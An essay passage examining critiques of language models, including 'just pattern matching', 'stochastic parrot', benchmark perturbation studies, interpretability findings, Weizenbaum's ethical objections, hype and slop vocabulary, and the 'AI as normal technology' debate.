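The point about reliability has held up better. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell asks why systems that beat people at advanced mathematics sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. She writes that such failures have persisted as the systems have improved, and that a model may answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with it in another.

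Other critics reject the idea that behavior could settle the matter. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the comment's reasoning to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, which was also Searle's target. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He argued that we infer intelligence from behavior because intelligence is usually the best explanation, and that the inference must account for everything else we know. We would also think less of a person's answers if we learned they came from a cellphone.

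Maudlin's standard applies to people and machines alike, and it explains why it was reasonable to look inside Deep Blue before deciding what its victory meant. But the lookup table shows only that an unintelligent system could give good answers. Language models cannot work by looking up replies, because such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so whether they are intelligent depends on what they do instead.

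Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence argues in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a letter to *Nature*, that we already know how language models produce their output, by statistical prediction of tokens, so we don't need intelligence to explain it. In his view, establishing that a machine is intelligent would take evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does. No machine could meet this standard, because machines are built out of mechanisms, and some mechanism will account for whatever a machine does. Vannacci exempts people because nobody fully understands how the mind works. By the same reasoning, if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, they would have shown that people are not intelligent.

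## What does "just pattern matching" claim, and is it true?

Vannacci argues that language models do nothing but predict tokens. Critics made a similar claim about the first well-known program that could hold a conversation, and they were right about that program.

### ELIZA, curve fitting and autocomplete

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for the most important keyword in a sentence, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a prewritten reply. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program matched "you" and "me", kept the word between them and printed "What makes you think I hate you?" If it found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk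 to it in private.

Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program in plain language, its "magic crumbles away" and people see "a mere collection of procedures". That was a fair account of ELIZA. Anyone with the script and a pencil could work out every reply in advance, so the keywords and templates fully explained the replies.

By the 2010s most AI research had moved to deep learning, and critics needed a different description. In 2018 Judea Pearl told Quanta Magazine that deep learning's impressive achievements "amount to just fitting a curve to data". Fitting a curve means finding a formula that passes close to the known points, then using it to guess others. Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, had a specific limit in mind. A program with years of weather records can learn that storms follow a falling barometer, but it cannot learn from those records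 whether pushing the needle down would bring a storm.

Pearl's argument is sound for a program that learns only which things occur together. But language models learn from text in which people report experiments and explain causes, and a model that can run programs can also carry out its own experiments. The phrase "curve fitting" describes the learning process without settling what a model learned.

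When chatbots became popular, critics called them "autocomplete", or sometimes "spicy autocomplete". Phone keyboards had been suggesting the next word for years, so most people understood the comparison.

### The octopus and the parrot

The most influential nothing-but phrase came from linguistics. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller published a paper that Elizabeth Weil, in a New York magazine profile of Bender, calls "the octopus paper." They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. Small talk goes well. Then the other castaway reports that a bear is attacking and asks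 how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it. Text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning. They also claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete the words "Three plus five equals". That same summer, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition in one test right when it was shown some examples first.

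Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random but with predictable odds. *In defense of stochastic parrots* gives the example of a starting hand in poker. Nobody can predict any one hand, but over many deals each kind of hand comes up at a stable rate.

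Most of the 2021 paper is about other subjects, which slides from a later talk by Bender (2025) summarize as the environmental and financial costs of ever larger models, badly documented training data full of dominant viewpoints, and synthetic text that can mislead people or reproduce systems of oppression. The paper became famous before it was published because Gebru left Google in December 2020, after managers told her to withdraw it or take her name off it. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Google fired Mitchell two months later.

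### What next-token prediction involves

Suppose a model receives the text "The soup was too hot to". It gives every token it knows a probability of coming next:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| eat | 60% |
| serve | 20% |
| drink | 15% |
| all others together | 5% |

A program then draws one token at random in these proportions, so it picks "eat" about six times in ten. The word "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot" refers to this random draw. The program adds the token to the text, gives the longer text back to the model and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

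During training the next token is already known, and the lower the probability the model gave it, the larger the penalty. The penalty is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.51 if the text continued with "eat" and 1.61 if it continued with "serve". The training program then changes each of the model's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. If the text continued with "serve", the probability of "serve" might rise from 20% to 20.1% the next time. Meta trained its largest Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*).

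This procedure specifies a task and how to score it, but not a method. The simplest method, counting which token followed each sequence in the training text, would not be enough, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, and almost none of them has ever been written. A model can do well only by using what sequences have in common. If the text is "347 + 286 =", the surest way to give "633" a high probability is to add the numbers.

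Developers then train the model further. Millière and Buckner describe one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's replies to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to produce replies that score well. In a newer form of training, a program marks the answers to problems in mathematics or coding, and training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely.

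Kelsey Piper's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), in The Argument, compares models before and after such training. When Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, which can only continue text, the model added "and the first president ever to resign under fire". A current chatbot, asked the same question in iambic pentameter, correctly began its poem with Rutherford B. Hayes. As Piper acknowledges, GPT-2 is also a small model from 2019, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the later training.

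One reader replied that every language model is still a next-token predictor, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that almost all the information comes from the first stage. The reader is right that the model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but later training changes what they mean. After the first stage, they estimate how often each token would come next in text written by people, while after reinforcement learning they favor tokens that led to high-scoring replies, whether or not anybody would have written them. Piper overstates the role of the later stages by crediting them with almost all of the intelligent behavior. Models as early as GPT-3 could translate a sentence before any such training if the prompt contained a few examples.

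Tools give a model information that neither stage of training can supply. Software around the model detects text in a certain format, runs it as a command and adds the result to what the model reads next. When a video game that Piper was modifying crashed, Claude found the latest screenshot on the computer, read the error message in it and repaired the code. No training text recorded which error had appeared on that computer. The model still produced its commands one token at a time.

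### What the word "just" adds

"It predicts the next token" accurately describes a language model's output. Adding "just" implies that this description leaves nothing more to explain. ELIZA's keywords and templates did fully explain its replies, but nobody can tell from "next-token prediction" whether a model will solve a particular equation or which mistake it will make.

Millière and Buckner call this error the redescription fallacy. People commit it when they argue that a system cannot have some mental ability because its workings can be described in simpler, less flattering terms, such as "statistical calculations" or "linear algebra". They write that, by the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The argument works only if there is evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the ability.

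The same argument about people would run as follows:

1. Everything a brain does consists of neurons firing.
2. Neurons firing is not understanding.
3. So brains do not understand anything.

The conclusion is false, and the error is in the second step. As McDermott argued in discussing Deep Blue, intelligence is made of parts that are not intelligent. Anyone who wants to keep the argument for language models needs a version of the second step that is true of token prediction and false of neurons. It could appeal to the fact that brains belong to bodies with needs, or to Searle's view that brains have causal powers that a program lacks. Critics would have to defend each of these differences on its own, and the word "just" does not help them do it.

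The comparison with neurons is also slightly inaccurate, because firing is how a brain works, while next-token prediction is what developers first trained the model to do. A closer human parallel would be "people are just what evolution selected for leaving descendants", which is roughly true but explains very little about how a person plays chess.

None of this shows that language models think. We can usefully describe a pocket calculator as adding, not only in terms of its transistors, but we don't credit it with understanding. Millière and Buckner conclude that a model's design, training task and data are often not enough to determine what it can do, so researchers have to test trained models and examine their inner workings.

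### Four claims in one phrase

People who say "just pattern matching" or "stochastic parrot" may be making any of four claims, and different evidence counts against each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model only repeats its training text | Correct answers to problems whose solutions the text does not contain |
| It fails on altered problems | About the same accuracy when someone changes the names, numbers or wording |
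| It has no internal model of what the text is about | Something inside it that tracks the subject, and whose alteration changes its answers accordingly |
| Its words lack reference or intent | Depends on what reference and intent require |

### Does it only repeat its training text?

Millière and Buckner treat this claim as the default hypothesis, to be ruled out by evidence. They take the extreme case from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine much like Maudlin's table of stored replies. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorize millions of examples, even when researchers assign the labels at random. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times documented models reproducing long passages of its articles word for word.

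OpenAI tested the claim on GPT-3's arithmetic by searching the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in its test. It found only 17, yet GPT-3 got about 80% of such sums right. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which there is no particular reason to expect from a system that looks up answers.

Researchers can control the training text completely if they invent a small language. In a 2018 test called SCAN, networks learned to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, then had to carry out combinations they had never seen. The first networks did badly. According to Millière and Buckner, many models of the type behind today's chatbots have since scored well or perfectly, some after changes to their design or extra training examples.

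The claim is false for current models. In 2026, AI proved conjectures that nobody had proved before, which leaves little room for argument. Memorization still inflates some scores, though. If a benchmark's questions are on the internet, a high score may measure recall.

### Does it fail on altered problems?

A model could produce new text and still depend on the surface of familiar problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, became the standard citation for this claim. They turned 100 word problems from a well-known set of grade-school mathematics into templates, changed the names and numbers to produce 50 variants of each, and tested 25 models on them. Accuracy fell consistently, and it fell much further, by up to 65%, when they added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday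 and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez repeated the names-and-numbers test on 20 of the models, excluding OpenAI's. They accounted for differences in difficulty between problems, which matters because the 5,000 questions came from only 100 originals. With this adjustment, eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the Apple researchers had reported, and accounting for that removed the effect in four of the eight. With only 100 original questions,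 a lack of significance is weak evidence that a model is unaffected. Długosz and colleagues also did not retest the effect of irrelevant sentences.

Other work suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve but does not disappear. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which uses the same 100 problems, only the small model GPT-4o mini collapsed when irrelevant material was added, and stronger models mostly handled rewording. The models in *GSM-SEM* (2026) lost an average of 2.4% on the Apple variants, but 8.3% when the meaning of the problems changed along with the names and numbers. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was no steadier on the variants when it could write and run code than when it reasoned in words.

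Apple's next paper caused a larger argument. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues in June 2025, tested "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also wrote less working, although they were well below their length limit. Telling them the correct procedure did not help.

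Critics replied that the puzzles had measured something other than reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some starting positions in another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution. With 15 disks, the Apple researchers wanted models to write out all 32,767 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, and nearly all their programs were correct.

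Neither side's evidence was as strong as it seemed. Many programming textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could have written one from memory. On the other hand, a model's accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden failure of reasoning. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has a 78% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks, a 36% chance for ten disks and almost none for 15. The Apple researchers are right that length limits cannot explain failures at eight or ten disks, but small slips can, and people copying out a thousand moves by hand would make them too.

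Google researchers designed a later test, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), around such slips. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong and at least three of four people solved it using only pen and paper. They then made variants by changing names, order or layout. The finished test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

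In November the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%. The standard is strict, since a model that is right 99% of the time meets it only 85% of the time. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right about one time in five, but nobody asked them the questions repeatedly.

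The kinds of mistakes are better evidence about pattern matching than the scores are. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, mostly by miscounting objects or misjudging positions and directions. When Gemini 4 Carbon had less time to reason, its score for runs of 16 fell by 42 points on mathematical questions but by only 3 points on visual ones. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked the question's actual wording and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. This is the failure that the parrot phrase predicts, and it happened in fewer than one attempt in a hundred across all 18 models. These proportions are approximate because another AI model sorted the errors.

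*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, shows a similar pattern. Of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models, 53% came from misperceiving something visible, 41% from failing to infer something hidden and 5% from faulty abstract reasoning. In Kelly and colleagues' data, people found logical deduction hardest, whereas the models almost always got it right and had most trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. The opposite result would be more likely if models matched patterns but could not reason. The leading models now solve most altered problems in text, but they still fail easy tasks, especially visual ones, more often than their best performances suggest.

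### Does it have an internal model of what the text is about?

To test this claim, researchers have to look inside a model. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal. They then trained a second program to read the position of every piece from the network's internal activity, and it was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network usually predicted moves that were legal on the new board.

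Anthropic did something similar in 2025 with a full-size language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that between reading "Dallas" and producing "Austin", the model had internal activity that represented Texas, which the prompt never mentions. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had worked in two steps to predict one token, so "it predicts the next token" was accurate but left out the intermediate step.

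Internal models can also be badly wrong. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in New York, and it gave nearly perfect directions. The map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that do not exist. When they closed 1% of the real streets, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

These results refute the general claim that language models have no internal models. The narrower claim that these internal models are patchy, and that good answers do not show which parts are accurate, could still be true. Researchers can test it one subject at a time, as Vafa and colleagues did for New York.

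### Do its words refer to anything, or express any intent?

Bender and Koller's octopus was meant to fail in an emergency, but that part of the argument has not held up, because a current chatbot gives sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. The chatbot has read trillions of tokens, including survival guides, while the octopus only overheard two people on a telegraph. Developers also now train models on pictures. Models still do worst on visual questions, so Bender and Koller were right that connecting words with things is difficult, but wrong that a language model could not begin to do it.

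A speaker may need less contact with the world to refer to things than their argument assumes. Hilary Putnam observed that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. In 2023 the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models, whose words also come from that community. If Putnam is right, a model's "elm" could refer to elms even if the model has never seen a tree. A critic can answer that using a community's words does not make the model a member of it. No experiment will settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about what the model does.

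Intent is harder for the models' defenders to argue. In October 2026, Salvaggio's *🎯🦜* went through the core passage of the 2021 paper sentence by sentence, beginning with the statement that a model's text is not "grounded in communicative intent". Salvaggio agrees, because people write to tell someone something, whereas a model produces text in response to a prompt. In his view, training on human conversation does not change that, since "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". He is less convinced by the paper's statement that the text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies put great effort into adjusting models to please an imagined reader.

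Whether a model has intent also depends on the definition. If intent means working toward a goal and choosing words that help reach it, models that carry out a day's work on their own have some form of it. If it means wanting to be understood, the way a person does, the question is close to Searle's about the Chinese Room, and a model's performance cannot settle it. Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning depends on which definition is used, because they define meaning in terms of the speaker's intent.

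### Description, warning or hypothesis?

The phrase soon spread far beyond linguistics. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", a line that Josh Tyson later used to introduce Bender to podcast listeners. The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Bender discussed the metaphor's influence on teaching in *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025). That summer, the historian of science James Gleick published an essay, "The Parrot in the Machine", in The New York Review of Books, which McCarty (2025) recommended to scholars of the digital humanities. By then people were applying the phrase to AI in general.

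In 2026 two of the people who coined "stochastic parrots" tried to narrow its meaning. Bender spoke to IEEE Spectrum in June and, according to AInauten's summary of *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, said that the phrase was a description and not an insult, and that it applied only to language models that generate synthetic text. She had never meant it as a label for all AI, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) she says that "AI" refers to no coherent set of technologies. Margaret Mitchell, in a post whose title says that AI is *not* a stochastic parrot, also separated language models from the larger systems that companies build around them. Salvaggio, who defends the 2021 paper, went further in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, preferring "stochastic flocks" to "stochastic parrots" as a description of AI agents.

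"Just pattern matching" is a better description of a model trained only to predict text than of one that has also had reinforcement learning. Even for the first kind, the word "haphazardly" is hard to reconcile with the Othello network.

Other uses of the phrase are warnings. The 2021 paper cautioned that fluent text leads people to imagine a person behind it who means it and answers for it, and Mitchell likewise wrote that the phrase guards against treating machines as human. Salvaggio similarly defines it as describing systems that produce fluent text "with no informed intention and operate without accountability". In June 2026 Bender and Inie, in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advised people to describe software by its purpose and to say that people, rather than systems, act. Such warnings can be useful even if models become very capable, since a company's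 chatbot cannot be sued for bad advice.

Sometimes, however, people use the phrase to make a prediction. In a November 2024 lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender told students that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life, a college newspaper. Read literally, this is false, because no system that was right by chance would get 97.8% on Kelly and colleagues' questions. Bender may have meant that training rewards likely text whether or not it is true. That is a fair complaint about the first stage of training, but it poorly describes a model whose developers have also rewarded it for thousands of correct answers.

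Piper considers the whole family of phrases "highbrow misinformation", the philosopher Joseph Heath's name for statements that are rarely false but nearly always misleading. Someone who says that models are right only by chance can retreat, when challenged, to saying that they predict tokens, which nobody disputes. The opposite mistake is also common. One reader of Piper's column, who was also annoyed by "stochastic parrot", complained about writers who treat the refutation of that phrase as proof that superintelligence is five to ten years away.

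## When did critics turn from what AI can do to what it is worth?

Someone can accept that a computer could do a job and still object to giving it the job. Joseph Weizenbaum made the best-known early argument of this kind in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), ten years after he described ELIZA. Critics now question AI's worth with words such as "snake oil", "slop" and "bubble", and only some of these criticisms depend on AI working badly.

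### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Weizenbaum saw "no way to put a bound" on how intelligent a computer could become in principle. But he expected its intelligence to remain alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer would learn from a different kind of life. He wrote that nobody knew how to make a computer wise, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

John McCarthy attacked the book in a review called "An Unreasonable Book". Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, used psychotherapy to explain what he had meant. His reasoning was roughly this:

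1. Treating people as less than whole persons dehumanizes them.
2. Some professionals have to do it for a while. Surgeons cannot cut into living flesh without some psychological distance, but after many years a lot of them see everyone, including themselves, as objects.
3. Patients whose therapist is a machine would learn to see themselves as objects too.
4. If that picture of a human being spread, it would cost human culture more than any cure was worth.

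He added that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, at a price.

The third step is a factual claim, and Weizenbaum had little evidence for it. His secretary's request to be alone with ELIZA suggests a different danger, that people will treat a program as a person. Now that many people confide in chatbots, researchers could find out which happens more often.

McCarthy's best objection was that a program that cures people does good, whatever it is made of. He argued that if a task is wrong, it is wrong for people as well as computers. McCarthy judged the treatment by its results for the patient, but Weizenbaum also considered what it would teach everyone about themselves. A trial showing that patients recovered could therefore settle McCarthy's question without fully answering Weizenbaum's.

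The rest of the exchange was less useful. McCarthy blamed "new left" politics for the book's positions and warned outsiders that a struggle over jobs at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum replied that people had once used "pinko" and "commie" for the same purpose. McCarthy also mistook Weizenbaum's argument about what computers should not do for one about what they cannot do. He listed as the book's first main point that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people, although Weizenbaum had written that it would be wrong to argue for impossibility from present ignorance.

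Weizenbaum also worried about power, and this objection gets stronger as the technology improves. The Pentagon was paying for research on speech recognition, and he expected governments to use it for surveillance. He cited a 1975 report in The New York Times that the National Security Agency was eavesdropping on virtually all cable and telex messages leaving the United States. He inferred that telephone calls were an exception only because computers could not yet understand speech.

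### Hype, snake oil, con, slop and bubble

Later critics made worth claims in shorter words, which are not interchangeable:

| Word | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Promises have run ahead of the evidence | The promised results, by the promised date |
| Snake oil | A particular product cannot do what its seller says | A fair test in which it does |
| Con | Sellers profit by misleading people about what AI is | Informed buyers who would buy it again |
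| Slop | Mass-produced output wastes the time of the people who receive it | Readers who know how it was made and still value it |
| Bubble | Investors have paid more than AI will earn | Profits that justify the prices |

"Hype" is the oldest and vaguest of these words. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) blames both AI researchers and journalists for unproven descriptions and promises. One of its examples is the claim that AI systems have general reasoning ability. That example is outdated two years later, since AI has now proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove, but the complaint may have been fair at the time.

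In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave "snake oil" a precise meaning, AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". They applied the term to some AI, mainly programs that claim to predict what people will do, such as which defendants will commit another crime. *AI Narrative Breakdown* describes software that some police forces bought to predict crimes much as scientists forecast earthquakes. In some cases, fewer than 1% of its predictions were accurate. A better language model would not fix such software, because people's lives are hard to predict.

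The word "con" adds an accusation of deceit. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna used it for their 2025 book, and in August 2026 Bender and Muldowney extended the argument to people who seek a middle ground, in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*. They wrote that people who turn to chatbots often have real needs, but that a real need does not make the product "beneficial, effective, or worth" its costs. That is logically correct, but it leaves open whether the product helps. Richard Susskind, who writes about the future of the professions, complains of "irrational rejectionism" in a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Is AI a Savior or a Con Part 2*. He is amazed by how many people who disparage ChatGPT have never used it. Critics can judge an AI company's labor practices without using its chatbot, but to judge whether the chatbot is effective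 they need evidence from someone who has used it.

"Slop" usually means text or pictures made with AI in bulk and with little care. Turner (2026), in *My relationship with AI is changing*, is a scientist who uses AI and thinks refusing a useful tool on principle is stubborn. But his inbox, his social feeds and many of the papers he reads are full of slop, and he has begun to lose interest in reading. He does not expect better models to help, because even if the prose were flawless, he would not want to spend an hour on something its author spent less than ten minutes "writing".

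Turner's best evidence comes from Nihar Shah, an editor of a machine-learning journal, who chose ten papers that the journal was already going to reject and contacted their authors. One withdrew, one was unavailable and one missed the meeting. Of the other seven, three could not answer basic questions about their own papers, three struggled with technical details, and the last had made major errors in a central claim. Shah had chosen papers that already looked bad, and Turner notes that the sample cannot show how common the problem is or how much of it AI caused. The checking took more than 20 hours, which illustrates the complaint that writing now takes little effort while reading still takes a lot.

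To call AI a "bubble" is to make a claim about prices, and investors in a bubble may still be right about the technology, as many were about the internet in 1999. Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that generative AI, "at least at current valuations", could come to a fairly swift end, and a year later he predicted that it would "soon flame out". Neither had happened by December 2026, so he was wrong about the timing, but that does not show that today's prices are right.

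People on both sides tend to treat all these words as one attitude. Mind Matters (2026), a site that promotes the view that minds are more than machines, criticized an article by Louis Rosenberg. The article listed "AI slop", "tech bubble" and "AI scaling has hit the wall" as signs of denial, the first stage of grief. Only the last is about what AI can do. Turner, for example, says he is drowning in what language models produce and denies nothing about their abilities.

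### Does "AI" name anything?

Bender also rejects the word "AI" itself, arguing in her January 2026 article that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, recommend products, match photos of faces and generate text, and even to programs that supposedly recognize criminals by their faces. Using one name for all of these, she writes, creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes, and the successes of one then lend credibility to another.

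Bender is right about that last effect. The success of protein prediction is no evidence that face-reading software works, even though both are called AI. *AI Narrative Breakdown* calls the loose usage "Zeitgeist AI" and cites a 2022 German report on public administration, which found that projects described as AI often used conventional software. Bender also reasonably says that discussions of AI may be incoherent unless they define the term for the purpose at hand. Casey Newton had defined it in 2024, telling readers that he meant generative AI and the language models behind it.

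The claim that these are separate systems has become weaker, because a single language model now translates, writes software, describes photographs and solves mathematical problems, and was not built for just one of these tasks. A vague word can also refer to something that matters. "Medicine" covers aspirin, surgery and a good deal of quackery, yet people can still argue sensibly about its future.

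Kagan-Kans (2026) replies on political grounds in *The left is missing out on AI*, arguing that the left has persuaded itself that AI is "something to hate, to mock, and to ignore". As an example, he quotes the magazine *n+1*, which called the word "intelligence" the industry's "foremost feat of marketing". He thinks this attitude leaves debate about a technology that could affect billions of livelihoods to the political right. His argument concerns the effects of dismissing AI, so it can't show that Bender is wrong about the term. But it does identify a risk in her approach, because people who stop using a word may also stop discussing what others use it to describe.

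### Powerful but slow

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor followed their book with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They consider AI a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. They think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

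Their prediction depends on separating four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and businesses adopt those products, and their use spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electricity until they had rebuilt their factories around small motors, which took decades. A language model may improve in months, but a hospital still has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy regulators before patients benefit.

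Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change society slowly and that most of the delay will come from adoption. Surveys such as those by Katja Grace and colleagues ask respondents to ignore adoption. Someone could therefore accept the shortest forecast for AI's abilities and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy.

Many readers took "normal" to mean "unimportant". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They pointed out that the spread of AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They also restated their thesis as a causal claim that benefits and risks come from deploying AI, and that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so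 it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

The economy has so far behaved much as they expected. In 2026 they could cite average growth, unemployment below five percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Narayanan also uses software as a test case, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need programmers and ship products only moderately faster.

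Critics have mostly attacked other parts of the argument. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, grants that the two are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But it argues that some of their predictions have failed or soon will, such as that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events like elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six of their theses, including slow diffusion, speed limits on AI progress, and the idea that controlling AI is enough without aligning it, or giving it the right goals.

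Slow diffusion is least plausible inside the companies that make AI. They can use their own models for research without waiting for hospitals or regulators, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI. Whether AI can speed up its own development in this way, known as recursive self-improvement, therefore matters a great deal to the theory.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organization and restated the position. They kept its central idea, that human and organizational change will set the pace more than progress in capabilities. They also kept resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main defense against AI risks. They still think AI does much worse on open-ended work than on tasks with checkable answers. When their own project had AI agents write research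 papers, expert reviewers rejected every paper.

They changed their position in three ways, or at least their emphasis:

- They now take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure it. In the 2025 guide they had treated it as a hypothetical development that would leave their framework intact. By September 2026 Narayanan was writing that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, is where human control "can break", and that it makes a better target for regulation than limits on computing power.
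- They call for "dramatic institutional change". They still oppose most restrictions on what AI companies may release, so the drastic changes would fall on everybody else.
- They criticize people who use bottlenecks as an excuse. When someone says that AI will cure most diseases, a skeptic may answer that clinical trials, not drug discovery, take the time. Kapoor and colleagues agree, and then ask how to make the trials faster. They also object to resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

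Kapoor and Narayanan separated their arguments about jobs and misuse, which readers had conflated. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they agreed that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan had described the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track".

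They prefer resilience to restriction because they think restricting models gains only a few months before others catch up. Nuclear controls work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They admit that resilience requires governments to pass laws, fund defenses and coordinate many agencies, which Washington does badly. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, because attackers can act before administration improves.

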